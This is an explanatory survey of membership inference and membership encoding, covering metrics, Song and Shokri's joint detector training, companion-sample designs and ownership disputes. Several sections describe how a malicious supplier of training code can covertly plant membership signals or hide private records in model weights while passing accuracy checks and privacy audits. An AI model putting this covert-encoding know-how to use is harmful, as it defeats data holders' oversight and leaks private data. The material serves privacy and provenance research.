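# Membership encoding: training models so that they reveal which data they were trained on

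## What membership encoding is and what it has to show

Membership encoding is a set of techniques for making a machine-learning model carry a signal about its training data. Someone sets up the signal before or during training, and a person with the right key can later use it to check whether the model was trained on particular data. The need typically arises in a dispute, such as when a publisher suspects that a company trained a language model on its archive of news articles and now sells access to the model. The company does not disclose its sources, so the publisher has to find out using only queries to the model and perhaps a downloaded copy.

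### Training, loss and memorisation

A model learns from a training set of records, such as images, documents or rows of a table. Each record in that set is called a member. Training adjusts the model's weights, its internal numbers, to lower the loss, which measures how badly the model predicts each record. For an image classifier, the loss is usually −log *p*, where *p* is the probability that the model gives to the correct label. The loss is 0.11 when *p* is 0.9 and 0.69 when *p* is 0.5. For a language model, the loss on a document is the same quantity averaged over its tokens, the words or pieces of words that the model predicts one at a time.

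Training lowers the loss on members directly and on other records only indirectly, so members tend to end up with a somewhat lower loss than comparable records the model wasn't trained on. Part of this gap comes from memorisation, meaning that the weights store something specific to the record as well as the patterns it shares with others. Neural networks have ample capacity for this. They can learn even randomly assigned labels, which have no pattern and so can only be memorised. *The Secret Sharer* (2018) reports that unintended memorisation remains a concern even when the model is not overtrained.

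Membership inference means deciding from a model's behaviour whether a given record was a member of its training set. *Membership Inference Attacks From First Principles* (Carlini, Chien and colleagues, 2021) defines it as a game. A challenger trains a model on a random sample of data, then flips a coin to decide whether to give the player a record from the training set or a fresh one from the same source. The player may query the model and must say which kind of record it is. The simplest strategy is to compute the model's loss on the record and answer "member" if the loss is below a threshold.

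### Measuring a membership test

Suppose a verifier, the person checking the claim, tests 10,000 records, of which 500 are members. The test flags 300 of the members and 95 of the 9,500 non-members.

- Recall, also known as the true positive rate (TPR), is the share of members that the test catches: 300/500, or 60%.
- The false positive rate (FPR) is the share of non-members that it flags: 95/9,500, or 1%.
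- Precision is the share of flagged records that really are members: 300/395, or 76%.

Precision depends on how common members are among the records tested. With only 50 members among the 10,000 records, the same TPR and FPR would give a precision of about 23%, and in a real dispute nobody outside the company knows the true proportion of members.

A cruder test might flag 475 of the 500 members but also 3,420 non-members, for a TPR of 95% and an FPR of 36%. Both tests have a balanced accuracy (the average of the success rates on members and on non-members) of 79.5%, but the cruder one produces 36 times as many false accusations, and only 12% of its accusations are correct. Balanced accuracy gives equal weight to missing members and wrongly accusing trainers, so it is a poor guide when a false accusation does more harm than a missed member.

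This happens with real models too. Carlini and colleagues applied the loss test to a classifier trained on half of CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small photographs, and got a balanced accuracy of 60%. Among the 1% of images with the lowest loss, which the test rates most likely to be members, only 48% were members. At an FPR of 0.1%, the test identified no members.

Many papers report the area under the ROC curve (AUC) instead. The ROC curve plots TPR against FPR as the threshold moves, and AUC is the probability that a random member scores higher than a random non-member. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect test gives 1. AUC has a similar flaw to accuracy, since it averages over false positive rates too high for any accuser to defend. Carlini and colleagues therefore recommend reporting the TPR at a fixed low FPR, which Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Membership Inference Attacks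 as Privacy Tools*, call the standard metric today. They also found that different tests, set to the same FPR, flagged largely different members. An accuser who can try several tests and report only a positive result therefore has a higher risk of making a false accusation than the FPR of any single test.

### Why ordinary inference is weak

A model that generalises well predicts unseen records nearly as well as its training records, so its performance reveals little about which records it was trained on. Membership is hard to detect in large language models because their trainers commonly make a single pass over the data.

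Hayes, Shumailov and colleagues (2025), in *Strong Membership Inference Attacks on Massive Datasets and (Moderately) Large Language Models*, asked whether better tests would help. They used LiRA, a method from Carlini and colleagues that trains many reference models, some with the record and some without, and checks which group the target model resembles. Even with more than 4,000 reference models of up to a billion parameters, the AUC stayed below 0.7 under typical training conditions. It rose when they departed from those conditions. For one small model, the AUC was 0.620 after one pass over all the data and 0.744 after two passes over half of it.

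Tests that need less compute do no better. In *OLMo-Detect*, Shi, Xiang and colleagues (2026) ran 18 of them on open models of up to 32 billion parameters, and the best average AUC was 0.68. *CheckMIABench* (2026) reports that no test it tried on Pythia models with 70 million to 2.8 billion parameters did significantly better than chance. Some earlier papers reported AUCs around 0.8, but they took members from before a model's cutoff date and non-members from after it, so a test could succeed by telling old text from new.

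*From Training Exposure to Membership Evidence* (Banaei, Shahzad and colleagues, 2026) gives the clearest measurement of the trace that one exposure leaves in a model. The team used OLMo 2 1B because its developer, the Allen Institute for AI, publishes the training data and their order. They re-ran the official 50-billion-token middle stage of training with one document, chosen by coin flip, inserted from each of 7,814 matched pairs. They compared the result with the institute's own run, which otherwise used the same data. Among 4,832 pairs in which both documents were new to the model and one was inserted once, the inserted document gained more likelihood than its partner in 85% of cases. One exposure therefore leaves a real trace, but the trace is a poor test of whether a single document was a member, with an AUC of 0.767 and a TPR of 3.8% at an FPR of 1%. At that threshold, if one document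 in twenty were a member, only 17% of the flagged documents would be members.

Even this result came from comparing the model with a near-perfect twin, which no outsider has. Without any reference model, the best AUC was 0.566. Some records are easier to detect. With a separate threshold for each kind of text, comparison with the twin identified 52% of the short, formulaic StackExchange posts, and the true positive rate was 79% for research papers inserted eight times.

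A publisher in court would also need to convince a third party that the model was trained on its data. Zhang, Das and colleagues (2024) call such evidence a training data proof in *Membership Inference Attacks Cannot Prove that a Model Was Trained*. They argue that ordinary membership inference cannot supply one, because the accuser cannot measure how the company's model would have behaved without the data, and so cannot bound the false positive rate.

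### Who writes the signal and who can read it

Membership encoding deliberately plants a trace of which data a model was trained on, instead of relying on whatever traces training happens to leave. *Robust Membership Encoding* (Song and Shokri, 2020) introduced the term for a scheme that writes one bit per record, to show whether it is a member, for a chosen part of the training set called the encoded set. Writing and reading the bits both require a secret key, a random value that an outsider cannot guess. The same idea extends to any arrangement made in advance so that membership can be read later, and three parties could make one.

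The trainer has the most freedom, because it controls the data, their order, the training code and the final weights. It can also give a verifier whatever access the verifier needs to read the signal. But a trainer with something to hide can choose not to write the signal.

*A Method to Facilitate Membership Inference Attacks in Deep Learning Models* (Chen and Pattabiraman, 2025) studies a malicious supplier of training code who neither owns the data nor watches the training run. The supplier alters the loss calculation and the model's structure, and afterwards can only send queries to the finished model. The data holder checks the model's accuracy and perhaps runs a standard privacy audit, but does not read the code. This assumption is plausible, because well over half of the participants in a survey the paper cites admitted to using outside code without inspecting it. Under these conditions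 the supplier identified more than 99% of members on average at an FPR of 0.1%, while the model's accuracy fell by less than 1%. These models were classifiers, so the comparison with the 3.8% above is loose, but it gives some idea of how much a deliberate signal can add.

A data owner controls the data only until publication. Before then, the owner can add a mark, a deliberate change that makes later training on the data detectable. One kind of mark is a canary, a randomly chosen and meaningless item. For example, Zhang and colleagues describe a news provider that puts a random nine-digit number in every article. If a model later assigns an unusually low loss to that number, compared with the other numbers the provider could have drawn, this is evidence that the model was trained on the article. The mark has to survive any filtering, mixing or repetition of the data during training, because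 the owner has no control over these steps.

Reading the signal requires either white-box access (to the weights and internal activations) or black-box access (only to the model's outputs to queries). Some black-box interfaces return a probability for every token or class, while others return only the answer. Du, Zhou and colleagues (2024), in *SoK*, surveyed 27 papers on detecting the unauthorised use of datasets and found that most methods work with black-box access. But almost all of them require either changing the data beforehand or a second dataset for comparison.

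### Three different claims

A positive result might support the claim that the trainer used a particular record, that the trainer used a particular dataset, or that the claimant owns the model. People easily confuse these claims, but each needs different evidence.

The claim about a single record is the hardest to establish, partly because popular text exists in many versions. Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Near-Duplicate Families Break Exact-Record Membership Inference*, fine-tuned language models on news stories that circulate in slightly different copies. They set their test to a false positive rate of 1% using models that had seen no version of the story. When they applied it to models that had seen only a different version, it flagged 99.7% of the absent records as members. The test was detecting real exposure to the story but attributing it to the wrong copy. Removing near-duplicates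 from the training data and retraining did not fix this, because looser variants got through the filter. *The Limits of AI Data Transparency Policy* (2026) goes further and calls membership inherently fuzzy, since anyone disclosing training data must first decide how finely to count it. A mark helps to the extent that other versions lack it, but anyone who copies the marked version may also copy the mark.

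Claims about a dataset are easier to support because weak evidence adds up. In the OLMo experiment, 13 matched pairs gave Banaei and colleagues an 80% chance of detecting training on a collection, at a 5% risk of a false alarm. *Membership and Dataset Inference Attacks on Large Audio Generative Models* (2025) found the same pattern in music and sound, where single samples were unreliable but fairly small collections gave statistically significant results. Pooling works only if the comparison documents are truly similar to the ones being tested. Research papers that Banaei and colleagues never inserted also became more likely under the retrained model because it had seen other research papers. This shift was nearly twice the effect of inserting a paper, and using a larger collection does not remove the error. A positive result for a dataset also does not mean that the trainer used every record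 in it.

Someone who says "this model is mine" is claiming that it derives from a model they trained. In the version of membership encoding that Song and Shokri describe, a trainer encodes the membership of some records under a secret key before releasing a model. If somebody later copies the model, the trainer gives the key and the records to a trusted service, which checks whether enough of the records are identified as members. Nobody disputes in this case that the data was used in training, and the encoded set works much like a password. A successful check ties the model to the holder of the key but doesn't establish who had rights in the data. The survey *Implicit Identity Technologies for LLMs* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) also distinguishes whether a model was trained on a given dataset from whether it derives from a given model.

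### Origins

Deliberately writing training data into a model began as an attack. *Machine Learning Models that Remember Too Much* (Song, Ristenpart and Shmatikov, 2017) describes a hospital or company that runs someone else's training code on private data, on a machine cut off from the network. The supplier of the code never sees the data or the training run. Only the model leaves the machine, so any stolen information must be stored in it. The data holder accepts the model if it is accurate on test data.

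If the supplier later obtains the weights, there are several places to hide data. The code can overwrite the lowest-order bits of each weight, which barely affect accuracy. It can add a term to the loss that rewards correlation between the weights and the secret values. Or it can use the sign of each weight to store one bit, by adding the penalty

$$P(\theta, s) = \frac{\lambda_s}{\ell} \sum_{i=1}^{\ell} \left|\max(0, -\theta_i s_i)\right|$$

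Here $\theta_i$ is a weight, $s_i$ is its secret bit written as +1 or −1, $\ell$ is the number of weights and $\lambda_s$ sets the strength of the penalty. A weight adds nothing to the penalty if its sign matches its bit, and an amount proportional to its size if not. The penalty looks to the data holder like regularisation, the ordinary practice of penalising large weights.

If the supplier can only query the model, the code adds synthetic inputs to the training data and chooses their labels to encode the secret. The model memorises these pairs, and the supplier later regenerates the inputs, submits them, and decodes the secret from the answers. With ten classes, each answer can encode three bits. Song and colleagues used this method to recover 17 complete face images from a gender classifier, at one bit per query. With access to the weights, they extracted 70% of a 10,000-document training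 set from a text classifier. Accuracy hardly changed in either case.

Copying whole records takes many bits, however. A raw CIFAR-10 image takes 24,576, and Chen and Pattabiraman calculate that even a degraded copy needs 1,960 synthetic inputs, which limits the query-only attack to a few dozen images. Song and colleagues mentioned, but did not pursue, the possibility that a supplier might want only to learn whether a known record was present, which would take far less information. Song and Shokri developed this idea. They encode one bit per record and train the classifier jointly with a second network that learns to tell the encoded set from the rest.

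## Training the model together with a membership detector

In the published version of their paper, *Membership Encoding for Deep Learning*, Song and Shokri (2020) use a small detector as the second network. It takes the classifier's response to a record and estimates whether the record is in the encoded set. Because training adjusts both networks, the classifier's responses to encoded records move towards a pattern that the detector can detect. The trainer then discards the detector and releases the classifier. Anyone with the secret key can build a working replacement detector later.

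### Writing the signal

The procedure has five steps.

1. The trainer chooses the encoded set from the training data. In the experiments this is a random 20%. Every other training record gets the label "nonmember", although the classifier trains on it too.
2. A secret number seeds a random number generator, which produces two clusters of synthetic records. One cluster gets the label "member" and the other "nonmember".
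3. The trainer attaches the detector to the classifier, either at a hidden layer or at the output.
4. Training alternates between two kinds of update. One teaches both networks to separate "member" from "nonmember", and the other teaches the classifier its ordinary task.
5. The trainer discards the detector and the synthetic records, and keeps the seed.

If a record consists of *q* numbers, the generator first draws a centre for each cluster and then scatters *n* points around each centre:

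$$\mu_{+},\ \mu_{-} \sim \mathcal{U}(\alpha,\beta)^q, \qquad x^{+} \sim \mathcal{N}(\mu_{+}, I_q), \qquad x^{-} \sim \mathcal{N}(\mu_{-}, I_q)$$

Each coordinate of a centre comes from a uniform distribution between α and β, and the points follow a Gaussian distribution with variance 1 in every coordinate. The squared distance between the centres averages *q*(β − α)²/6, so in high dimensions the clusters lie far apart. For CIFAR-10 images, which have 3,072 values each, the centres would typically be about 23 units apart if β − α were 1, while the points of each cluster would vary by only about 1 unit in any given direction. The synthetic records don't look like photographs or patient files, and the method doesn't require them to.

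Write $h_\theta(x)$ for the part of the classifier's response that the detector reads, where θ stands for the classifier's weights. The detector, with weights φ, turns this into a probability $d_\phi(h_\theta(x))$ that the record carries the label "member". With *z* = 1 for that label and *z* = 0 for the other, the encoding loss is

$$L_{\text{enc}} = -\Big[z \log d_\phi(h_\theta(x)) + (1-z)\log\big(1-d_\phi(h_\theta(x))\big)\Big]$$

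The paper omits the minus sign from the formula in both the text and the pseudocode. Without it, minimising the loss would push the detector's probability towards 0 for records labelled "member", and the loss could fall without limit. The loss curves in the paper converge, so the mistake is almost certainly in the write-up and not in the experiments.

The classification loss is the usual $L_{\text{ce}} = -\log f_\theta(x)_y$, where $f_\theta(x)_y$ is the probability that the classifier gives to the correct class *y*.

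In each round the trainer draws a small batch from the encoded set, the other training records and both synthetic clusters, and updates

$$\phi \leftarrow \phi - \eta_d \nabla_\phi L_{\text{enc}}, \qquad \theta \leftarrow \theta - \eta_d \nabla_\theta L_{\text{enc}}$$

where $\eta_d$ is the step size. After one or more of these updates, the trainer draws a separate batch from the real training data only and updates the classifier on its task, with step size $\eta_f$:

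$$\theta \leftarrow \theta - \eta_f \nabla_\theta L_{\text{ce}}$$

Membership encoding differs from ordinary membership inference in that it updates θ on the encoding loss. An ordinary test can also train a detector, but it leaves the classifier unchanged, so the detector can only use differences that already exist between members and non-members. In membership encoding, the error signal passes back through the detector into the classifier and creates those differences. Song and Shokri alternate the updates instead of adding the two losses because the losses cover different data, including synthetic records that are essentially noise and have no correct class.

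### Why the scheme needs synthetic data

The synthetic clusters are there so that an attacker can read membership from the model after training. A detector trained only on real records could separate the encoded set during training, but only the classifier is kept afterwards. The attacker would need examples of both labels to train a new detector, and in the attack that Song and Shokri consider, the attacker supplies the training code but never gets the training data.

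During training, the shared detector pushes the model's responses to encoded records towards its responses to the synthetic "member" cluster, and its responses to other records towards those for the "nonmember" cluster. Later the reader uses the same seed to regenerate the synthetic records, runs them through the released model and trains a new detector on the responses. The experiments used 1,000 synthetic records, 500 per cluster, and trained the new detector for 80 passes over them. No real records are used to train this detector. It classifies a photograph as a member if the model's response to it resembles the responses to the "member" cluster.

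An owner who trained the model in-house could save the original detector. The seed is more convincing, though, because a saved detector is a large set of numbers that its holder could have tuned. *MeMark* (Riaño, Abad and colleagues, 2026) measures how much a tuned reader can add. It hides an identifier of several dozen bits in spiking neural networks, whose neurons accumulate input until they cross a threshold and fire. The team read each bit by checking whether a chosen neuron was above or below its own threshold. With the wrong input, these readings matched the hidden bits 51.6% of the time, close to chance. When the team trained a decoder to read the same neurons, the match on wrong inputs rose to 71.5%. Song and Shokri also use a trained reader, but the seed fixes its training data, which leaves the holder much less room for tuning.

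### Hidden activations or outputs

With white-box access, the detector takes hidden activations as input. Hidden layers have many more dimensions than the task needs, so they can also carry a membership signal. For CIFAR-10, Song and Shokri used a random 20% of the units in one late layer. The classification and detector losses fell together, and the classification loss settled at the same level for encoded records as for other training records. The membership signal therefore did not come simply from overfitting the encoded records, which is the usual source.

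With black-box access the detector can read only the output probabilities, which already have a job to do. They also lie between 0 and 1, and moving them far enough to carry a signal would change the answers. Song and Shokri therefore give the detector the logarithms. If $a_c$ is the classifier's raw score for class *c*, then

$$\log f_\theta(x)_c = a_c - \log \sum_j e^{a_j}$$

For a given record, the log-probabilities are the raw scores minus a single constant, and they have no lower limit. Suppose a model gives a photograph of a cat a probability of 0.98 for "cat" and 0.0001 for "ship". Reducing "ship" to 0.000001 changes each probability by less than 0.0001, but it lowers the natural logarithm for "ship" by 4.6. The membership signal can therefore be encoded in the ranking and spacing of unlikely classes, which users normally ignore. The detector needs precise probabilities for these classes.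 A service that rounds to three decimals would return zero for "ship" in both cases, and one that returns only the winning class would give the detector no probabilities at all.

The output still can't carry both signals without a trade-off. In black-box encoding, the classification loss ended up higher on the encoded records than on the other training records, the reverse of what ordinary membership inference looks for. Chen and Pattabiraman object more generally that when one output has to carry both a record's label and its membership, strengthening one signal weakens the other. They avoid the conflict by moving the membership signal to a separate companion input for each record. They left black-box encoding out of their experiments because it targets only part of the training set, so they argue that it involves this trade-off but don't measure it.

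### How well the detector works

Song and Shokri tested the method on four datasets. Purchase contains shopping histories, with 150,000 records for training and 30,000 for testing. The Texas hospital data have 50,000 discharge records for training and 10,000 for testing. The other two are MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, and CIFAR-10, with 50,000 training and 10,000 test images. The networks were small by current standards. The Purchase network had two hidden layers of 256 and 128 units, and the CIFAR-10 network was either a nine-layer VGG-type convolutional network or a 32-layer residual network.

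On CIFAR-10 with VGG and 10,000 encoded images, the detector had a precision of 0.92, a recall of 0.98 and an AUC of 0.98. The classifier's test accuracy was 89.7%, and it stayed between 88.5% and 90% as the encoded set grew to 35,000 images. On Purchase, test accuracy stayed above 98% throughout. A trainer who checks only accuracy would therefore not notice the encoding, which matters for both the attack and the owner.

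These figures also determine the false positive rate, given the number of records tested. If the detector scored $N_e$ encoded records and $N_t$ unseen test records, with precision *P* and recall *R*, it flagged $R N_e$ encoded records correctly and $R N_e(1-P)/P$ test records wrongly. The false positive rate is therefore

$$\text{FPR} = \frac{N_e}{N_t}\cdot\frac{R(1-P)}{P}$$

For CIFAR-10 with 10,000 encoded images, 9,800 correct flags at a precision of 0.92 imply about 852 wrong ones. If the detector scored all 10,000 test images, the false positive rate is about 8.5%. Because the table rounds to two decimals, the true rate could be from about 7.9% to 9.2%. The same calculation gives about 2.3% for the Texas hospital records, where the encoded and test sets also have 10,000 records each.

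The table below applies the formula to the experiment in which Song and Shokri enlarged the encoded set step by step. The precision, recall and AUC columns are their results, and the last column is calculated with the formula.

| Dataset | Encoded records | Share of training set | Precision | Recall | AUC | Implied FPR |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 10,000 | 20% | 0.92 | 0.98 | 0.98 | 8.5% |
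| CIFAR-10 | 15,000 | 30% | 0.91 | 0.98 | 0.96 | 15% |
| CIFAR-10 | 20,000 | 40% | 0.85 | 1.00 | 0.93 | 35% |
| CIFAR-10 | 25,000 | 50% | 0.84 | 1.00 | 0.88 | 48% |
| CIFAR-10 | 30,000 | 60% | 0.84 | 0.99 | 0.84 | 57% |
| CIFAR-10 | 35,000 | 70% | 0.83 | 0.99 | 0.77 | 71% |
| Purchase | 30,000 | 20% | 0.85 | 1.00 | 0.94 | 18% |
| Purchase | 35,000 | 23% | 0.83 | 1.00 | 0.91 | 24% |
| Purchase | 40,000 | 27% | 0.83 | 0.98 | 0.88 | 27% |
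| Purchase | 45,000 | 30% | 0.80 | 0.86 | 0.82 | 32% |
| Purchase | 50,000 | 33% | 0.79 | 0.90 | 0.79 | 40% |
| Purchase | 55,000 | 37% | 0.64 | 0.67 | 0.50 | 69% |

The calculation assumes that the detector scored every test record and that these were the only nonmembers. The last row supports this. Its AUC of 0.50 means that the detector did no better than chance, so its precision should equal the proportion of encoded records among those it scored. With 55,000 encoded and 30,000 test records, that proportion is 0.65, and the reported precision is 0.64. If the nonmembers had also included the other 95,000 training records, the expected precision would have been 0.31. The FPRs in the table were therefore measured on records that the model had never seen.

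On CIFAR-10, precision falls only from 0.92 to 0.83 while the implied false positive rate rises from 8.5% to 71%. Precision reflects little of this increase because the encoded set grows while the test set stays the same size. In the last CIFAR-10 row, a detector that flagged every image would have a precision of 0.78.

The implied FPR is also close to the share of the training set that was encoded, for shares of 40% and above on CIFAR-10 and in the first five rows for Purchase. A likely explanation is that nothing distinguishes a randomly chosen photograph from the rest of the training set, so the network can't learn a rule for membership and has to memorise each record's membership separately. It has memorised nothing about an unseen photograph, so it outputs "member" about as often as it did for real records during training. If this is right, a smaller encoded set should produce fewer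 false positives. The two smallest shares on CIFAR-10 and the Texas result are consistent with this, since all three have an FPR well below the share encoded.

Memorising individual records uses up a model's capacity, so its size matters. Specifying which 30,000 of 150,000 Purchase records are encoded takes about 108,000 bits, and the Purchase network has only about 187,000 weights, which must also do the classification. Specifying 10,000 of 50,000 CIFAR-10 images takes about 36,000 bits, in a larger network. Song and Shokri suggest that VGG's greater capacity and flexibility may explain why its encoding degrades more slowly. Capacity is a less convincing explanation for the drop in AUC from 0.79 to 0.50 at the bottom of the table, because going from 50,000 to 55,000 encoded records adds only about 3% to the number of bits. Each row appears to come from one trained model, so the drop could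 also be due to a single run in which the joint training failed.

Even the best of these results is much too weak to support an accusation about a single record. At a TPR of 98% and an FPR of 8.5%, if one record in twenty were encoded, only 38% of the flagged records would actually be encoded. The high AUC suggests that a stricter threshold would do better, but precision, recall and AUC don't show how many members the detector would still catch at an FPR of 0.1%. At that FPR, Chen and Pattabiraman's companion inputs caught more than 99% of members.

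### Incomplete records

Someone checking a model may have only a damaged or censored copy of a record. Song and Shokri tested this by blanking out part of each CIFAR-10 image, which measures 32 by 32 pixels, before giving it to the VGG model. The results for a blank in the centre were:

| Width of the blank | White-box recall | White-box AUC | Black-box recall | Black-box AUC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
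| 4 pixels | 0.89 | 0.96 | 0.52 | 0.91 |
| 8 pixels | 0.67 | 0.89 | 0.20 | 0.82 |
| 12 pixels | 0.27 | 0.71 | 0.02 | 0.67 |
| 16 pixels | 0.12 | 0.60 | 0.01 | 0.58 |

According to the abstract, the method can determine the membership of "significantly redacted" records. For images, these figures support a weaker claim. White-box reading still works with a small blank, but when a 16-pixel square (a quarter of the image) is missing, the detector finds only 12% of the encoded images. Blanking the border instead gave a lower AUC at every width. When an 8-by-8 blank was moved around the image, white-box recall was between 0.67 and 0.71 at the four central positions and at least 0.80 everywhere else, perhaps because the centre usually contains the object.

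Nearly all the additional errors are missed members. Again assuming equal numbers of encoded and test images, the white-box FPR stays between 5% and 9% as the blank grows, and the black-box FPR falls from about 4.5% to 0.1%. A damaged image no longer triggers the memorised response, so the detector classifies it like any other unfamiliar record. The black-box detector's threshold also seems poor. With the smallest blank, the detector still ranks images well (AUC 0.91) but flags only half of the encoded ones. A reader with some known examples could probably identify more members by lowering the threshold.

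A detector that tolerates missing pixels may well also flag near-duplicates that the trainer never used, though the experiment doesn't test this directly.

### Changes to the released model

People who receive a model often adapt it to another task or shrink it, for example by pruning, which sets the smallest weights to zero. In Song and Shokri's plain pruning test, encoding performance and classification accuracy both fell as they pruned more weights.

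They also tried a version they call adversarial pruning, in which the adversary is the supplier of the training and pruning code, who wants the encoding to survive. After zeroing the smallest weights, they attached a new detector and repeated the joint training for 20 passes over the data, holding the zeroed weights at zero. With 70% of the weights zeroed, the VGG model lost almost no accuracy and only a little of its encoding. The result shows that a supplier can rewrite the encoding while compressing the model, but it doesn't show whether the encoding would survive someone trying to erase it.

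To test adaptation, the researchers took models trained on CIFAR-10, replaced the output layer and trained them for 60 passes on STL-10, a similar collection with 5,000 training images and different classes. The detector's performance on CIFAR-10 membership, checked every ten passes, stayed stable for both VGG and the residual network. The learning rate was low (0.001) and nobody was trying to remove the signal, so this is evidence about ordinary reuse.

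Replacing the output layer also removes the part of the model that holds a black-box signal. Riaño and colleagues measured both black-box and white-box signals in a spiking language model with 215 million parameters. After they replaced and retrained its output layer, the bits stored in the outputs became unreadable, with an error rate of 51%, while the bits stored inside the network were unchanged. A verifier who expects a suspect to adapt the model therefore has good reason to insist on white-box access.

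### Ownership and privacy attacks

Song and Shokri propose two uses for membership encoding. The first is the ownership check described earlier, which they argue a thief is very unlikely to fake because passing it requires knowing both the seed and the encoded records. Neither use involves proving to a data owner that a model was trained on the owner's data.

The second is an attack by the supplier of the training code, who picks out records that share a sensitive attribute and encodes their membership without the data holder's knowledge. In one of two extensions the paper sketches, a supplier who knows most of a record, such as a DNA sequence with a gap, could fill the gap in every plausible way and keep the version the detector rates most likely to be a member. The detector's tolerance of missing pieces makes this harder, since candidates that differ only slightly may all score alike.

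The other extension combines membership encoding with the older technique of hiding raw data in a model. The supplier hides only the sensitive attributes of each record, together with a short code computed from its other attributes. To look somebody up, the supplier first checks whether the person's record is encoded, then uses the code to find the hidden attributes. Without the membership check, the supplier could mistake a stranger with a matching code for someone in the data. The check also saves space, because the model doesn't have to store whole records.

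### What would make it evidence that a dataset was used

The first obstacle is that the signal records a label the trainer chose. Suppose a company trains on a publisher's photographs but leaves them out of the encoded set. The algorithm then trains the model so that the detector returns "nonmember" for them, and an honest reading of the signal would seem to clear the company. The opposite error is also possible, because the encoding updates and the classification updates use separate batches. A trainer could label a photograph "member" without ever using it to train the classifier. For the signal to show whether a record was used to train the classifier, someone other than the trainer would have to choose the encoded set and confirm that the same records went into both kinds of update.

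Encoding every training record doesn't solve the problem, because the algorithm also needs real records labelled "nonmember". Without them, the detector would learn to call anything that looks like a photograph a member. The trainer could use outside photographs as nonmembers, but the encoding updates would then change the classifier's weights in response to those photographs too, so they would no longer be unseen data. To measure the false positive rate, the verifier would need another set of comparable photographs that had not been used in training at all.

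A better design might be to split the disputed dataset by coin flips, label one half "member" and the other "nonmember", and train on both. A model that never went through this process contains no information about the coin flips, so the detector's answers should match them only by chance. The wrong labels on half of the training records no longer matter, because the evidence is the match with the split. Riaño and colleagues use the same principle. They draw 64 secret bits at random and accept a claim if at least 51 match, which has about a one in a million chance of happening with an unrelated model. In their tests, all 20 genuine keys passed, and none of 30,000 new random keys did, on either the 20 marked models or a clean one.

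The Song–Shokri detector also needs controls on clean models. The 8.5% above is the false-flag rate on unseen images for a model that carries the signal, but in an ownership dispute the model may carry no signal. The two synthetic clusters are so far apart that a new detector can probably separate them in almost any network. Real photographs will then land on one side or the other for reasons unrelated to membership, and might all land on the "member" side. Only tests on independently trained models can show how often that happens.

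It also makes fraud possible. A dishonest claimant could pick any seed, build a detector for someone else's model, look for photographs that the detector classifies as members and present those as the encoded set. Riaño and colleagues tried the equivalent against their own scheme and found that a key fitted to a model after inspecting it can pass verification. To prevent this, they require the owner to commit to the key before releasing the model. The owner computes a cryptographic hash of the key, the owner's identity, the release and the exact model file, and registers the hash with an outside timestamping service. The hash reveals nothing useful about the key, but the owner can't change the key afterwards without detection. For a membership detector, the commitment would have to cover the seed, the list of encoded records and the detector's threshold.

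A timestamp stops a claimant from fitting the evidence to an existing model, but not from registering evidence designed to work on nearly any model. In *False Claims against Model Ownership Resolution*, Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2023) assume that every claimant must register the evidence before the accused model exists. They construct slightly altered images that push many independently trained models towards the same wrong answers, and register those. Their false claims succeeded against all the ownership schemes they tested, including in a trial on Amazon's commercial image-recognition service. They didn't test membership encoding, but a claimant who can choose both the seed and the records might find a combination that works on many models.

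The decision threshold affects this risk. Liu and colleagues describe a judge who fixes one threshold in advance for all claims. A threshold set at the highest score among a few independent models tends to be low, so another innocent model may exceed it. A threshold based on the lowest score among known copies protects innocent models better, but a thief can avoid detection by altering the copy slightly. For membership encoding, a stricter threshold would help less than preventing the claimant from choosing the seed and split, for example by deriving both from a public random draw made after the claimant has registered the dataset.

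## Other ways a trainer can write membership into a model

The Song–Shokri detector infers membership from the model's response to a record, and that response must also contain the correct answer. Later designs put the membership signal elsewhere, and they differ in what the trainer adds, what the model stores and how someone recovers the signal.

| Design | What the trainer adds | What the model stores | How a reader recovers it |
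|---|---|---|---|
| Companion samples | A synthetic record for each real one | The label of each synthetic record | Rebuild the synthetic record and check the model's loss on it |
| Overfitting on chosen records | Extra passes over a small set | An unusually close fit to that set | Compare the fit with that on similar records |
| Index prediction | An output with one unit per training record | Each record's position in the training set | Submit the record and check the output's confidence |
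| Document identifiers | A name or number for each document | A link between the document's content and its identifier | Ask a question and read the citation |

### Companion samples

Chen and Pattabiraman describe an attack in which a supplier of training code uses a synthetic companion image to secretly encode each record's membership. The code computes a hash of the record, a short string that changes completely if any part of the record changes. The hash seeds a random number generator, which produces an image of pure noise with a fixed mean and spread. The code gives this companion the same class label as the real image, and the model trains on both. The noise contains no information about the label, so the model can learn the companion's label only by memorising that image.

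To test a record, the reader hashes it, rebuilds the companion and submits it to the model. A very low loss means that the model trained on the companion and, if the code ran as written, on the record too. The test doesn't use the model's response to the record itself.

The first version mixed companions with real images. It identified 52.07% of members on average at an FPR of 0.1%, and the model's test error rose by 16.45%. The last figure is apparently a relative increase, since the paper also describes a fall in accuracy from 62.02% to 59.1% as a 7.3% increase in test error.

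Song and colleagues had already used synthetic inputs to covertly extract data from a model, and they could read that data from the predicted labels alone. Labels are not enough to test for membership reliably, because with ten classes a model's prediction on unfamiliar noise will match the expected label about one time in ten, which gives a label-only test an FPR of around 10%. An FPR of 0.1% requires the loss on a memorised companion to be lower than almost any loss that could arise by chance.

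The mixture prevented this because the network used batch normalisation, a common type of layer that rescales internal signals using their mean and variance. Photographs and noise produce very different signals, so a mean and variance computed over both don't fit either one well. As a result, the model classified photographs less accurately and memorised companions less firmly. Chen and Pattabiraman added a second normalisation layer for companions beside each existing one. The network uses this layer only when an input has the companions' fixed mean and spread.

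Across all settings, this change raised the TPR to 99.8% and cut the accuracy loss by 70%. The main experiments used 12,500 training images from each of five datasets: CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100, house numbers, traffic signs and slides of colorectal tissue. On average, the TPR was 99.99% at an FPR of 0.1%, and accuracy fell by 0.77 percentage points. Across 13 network architectures on CIFAR-10, the TPR averaged 99.72% and the accuracy loss averaged 0.85 points. If one record in twenty were a member, about 98% of the records flagged at these rates would be members, compared with 38% for the Song–Shokri detector on CIFAR-10. Standard privacy audits did not detect the leakage.

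The reader needs no reference models, since one threshold works for every record. But training took 165 minutes rather than 85, because the model had to process a companion along with every image. When companions replaced a random 30% of the images at each step, training took 108 minutes and the TPR was still 99.82%, with an accuracy loss of 1.1 points.

How well the method works also depends on the network. The TPR stayed above 99% in a network with 1.47 million weights but dropped to 45% in one with 0.57 million, which was too small to classify well anyway. It was 48% in a network without normalisation layers. All of these models were image classifiers, and Chen and Pattabiraman leave language models to future work.

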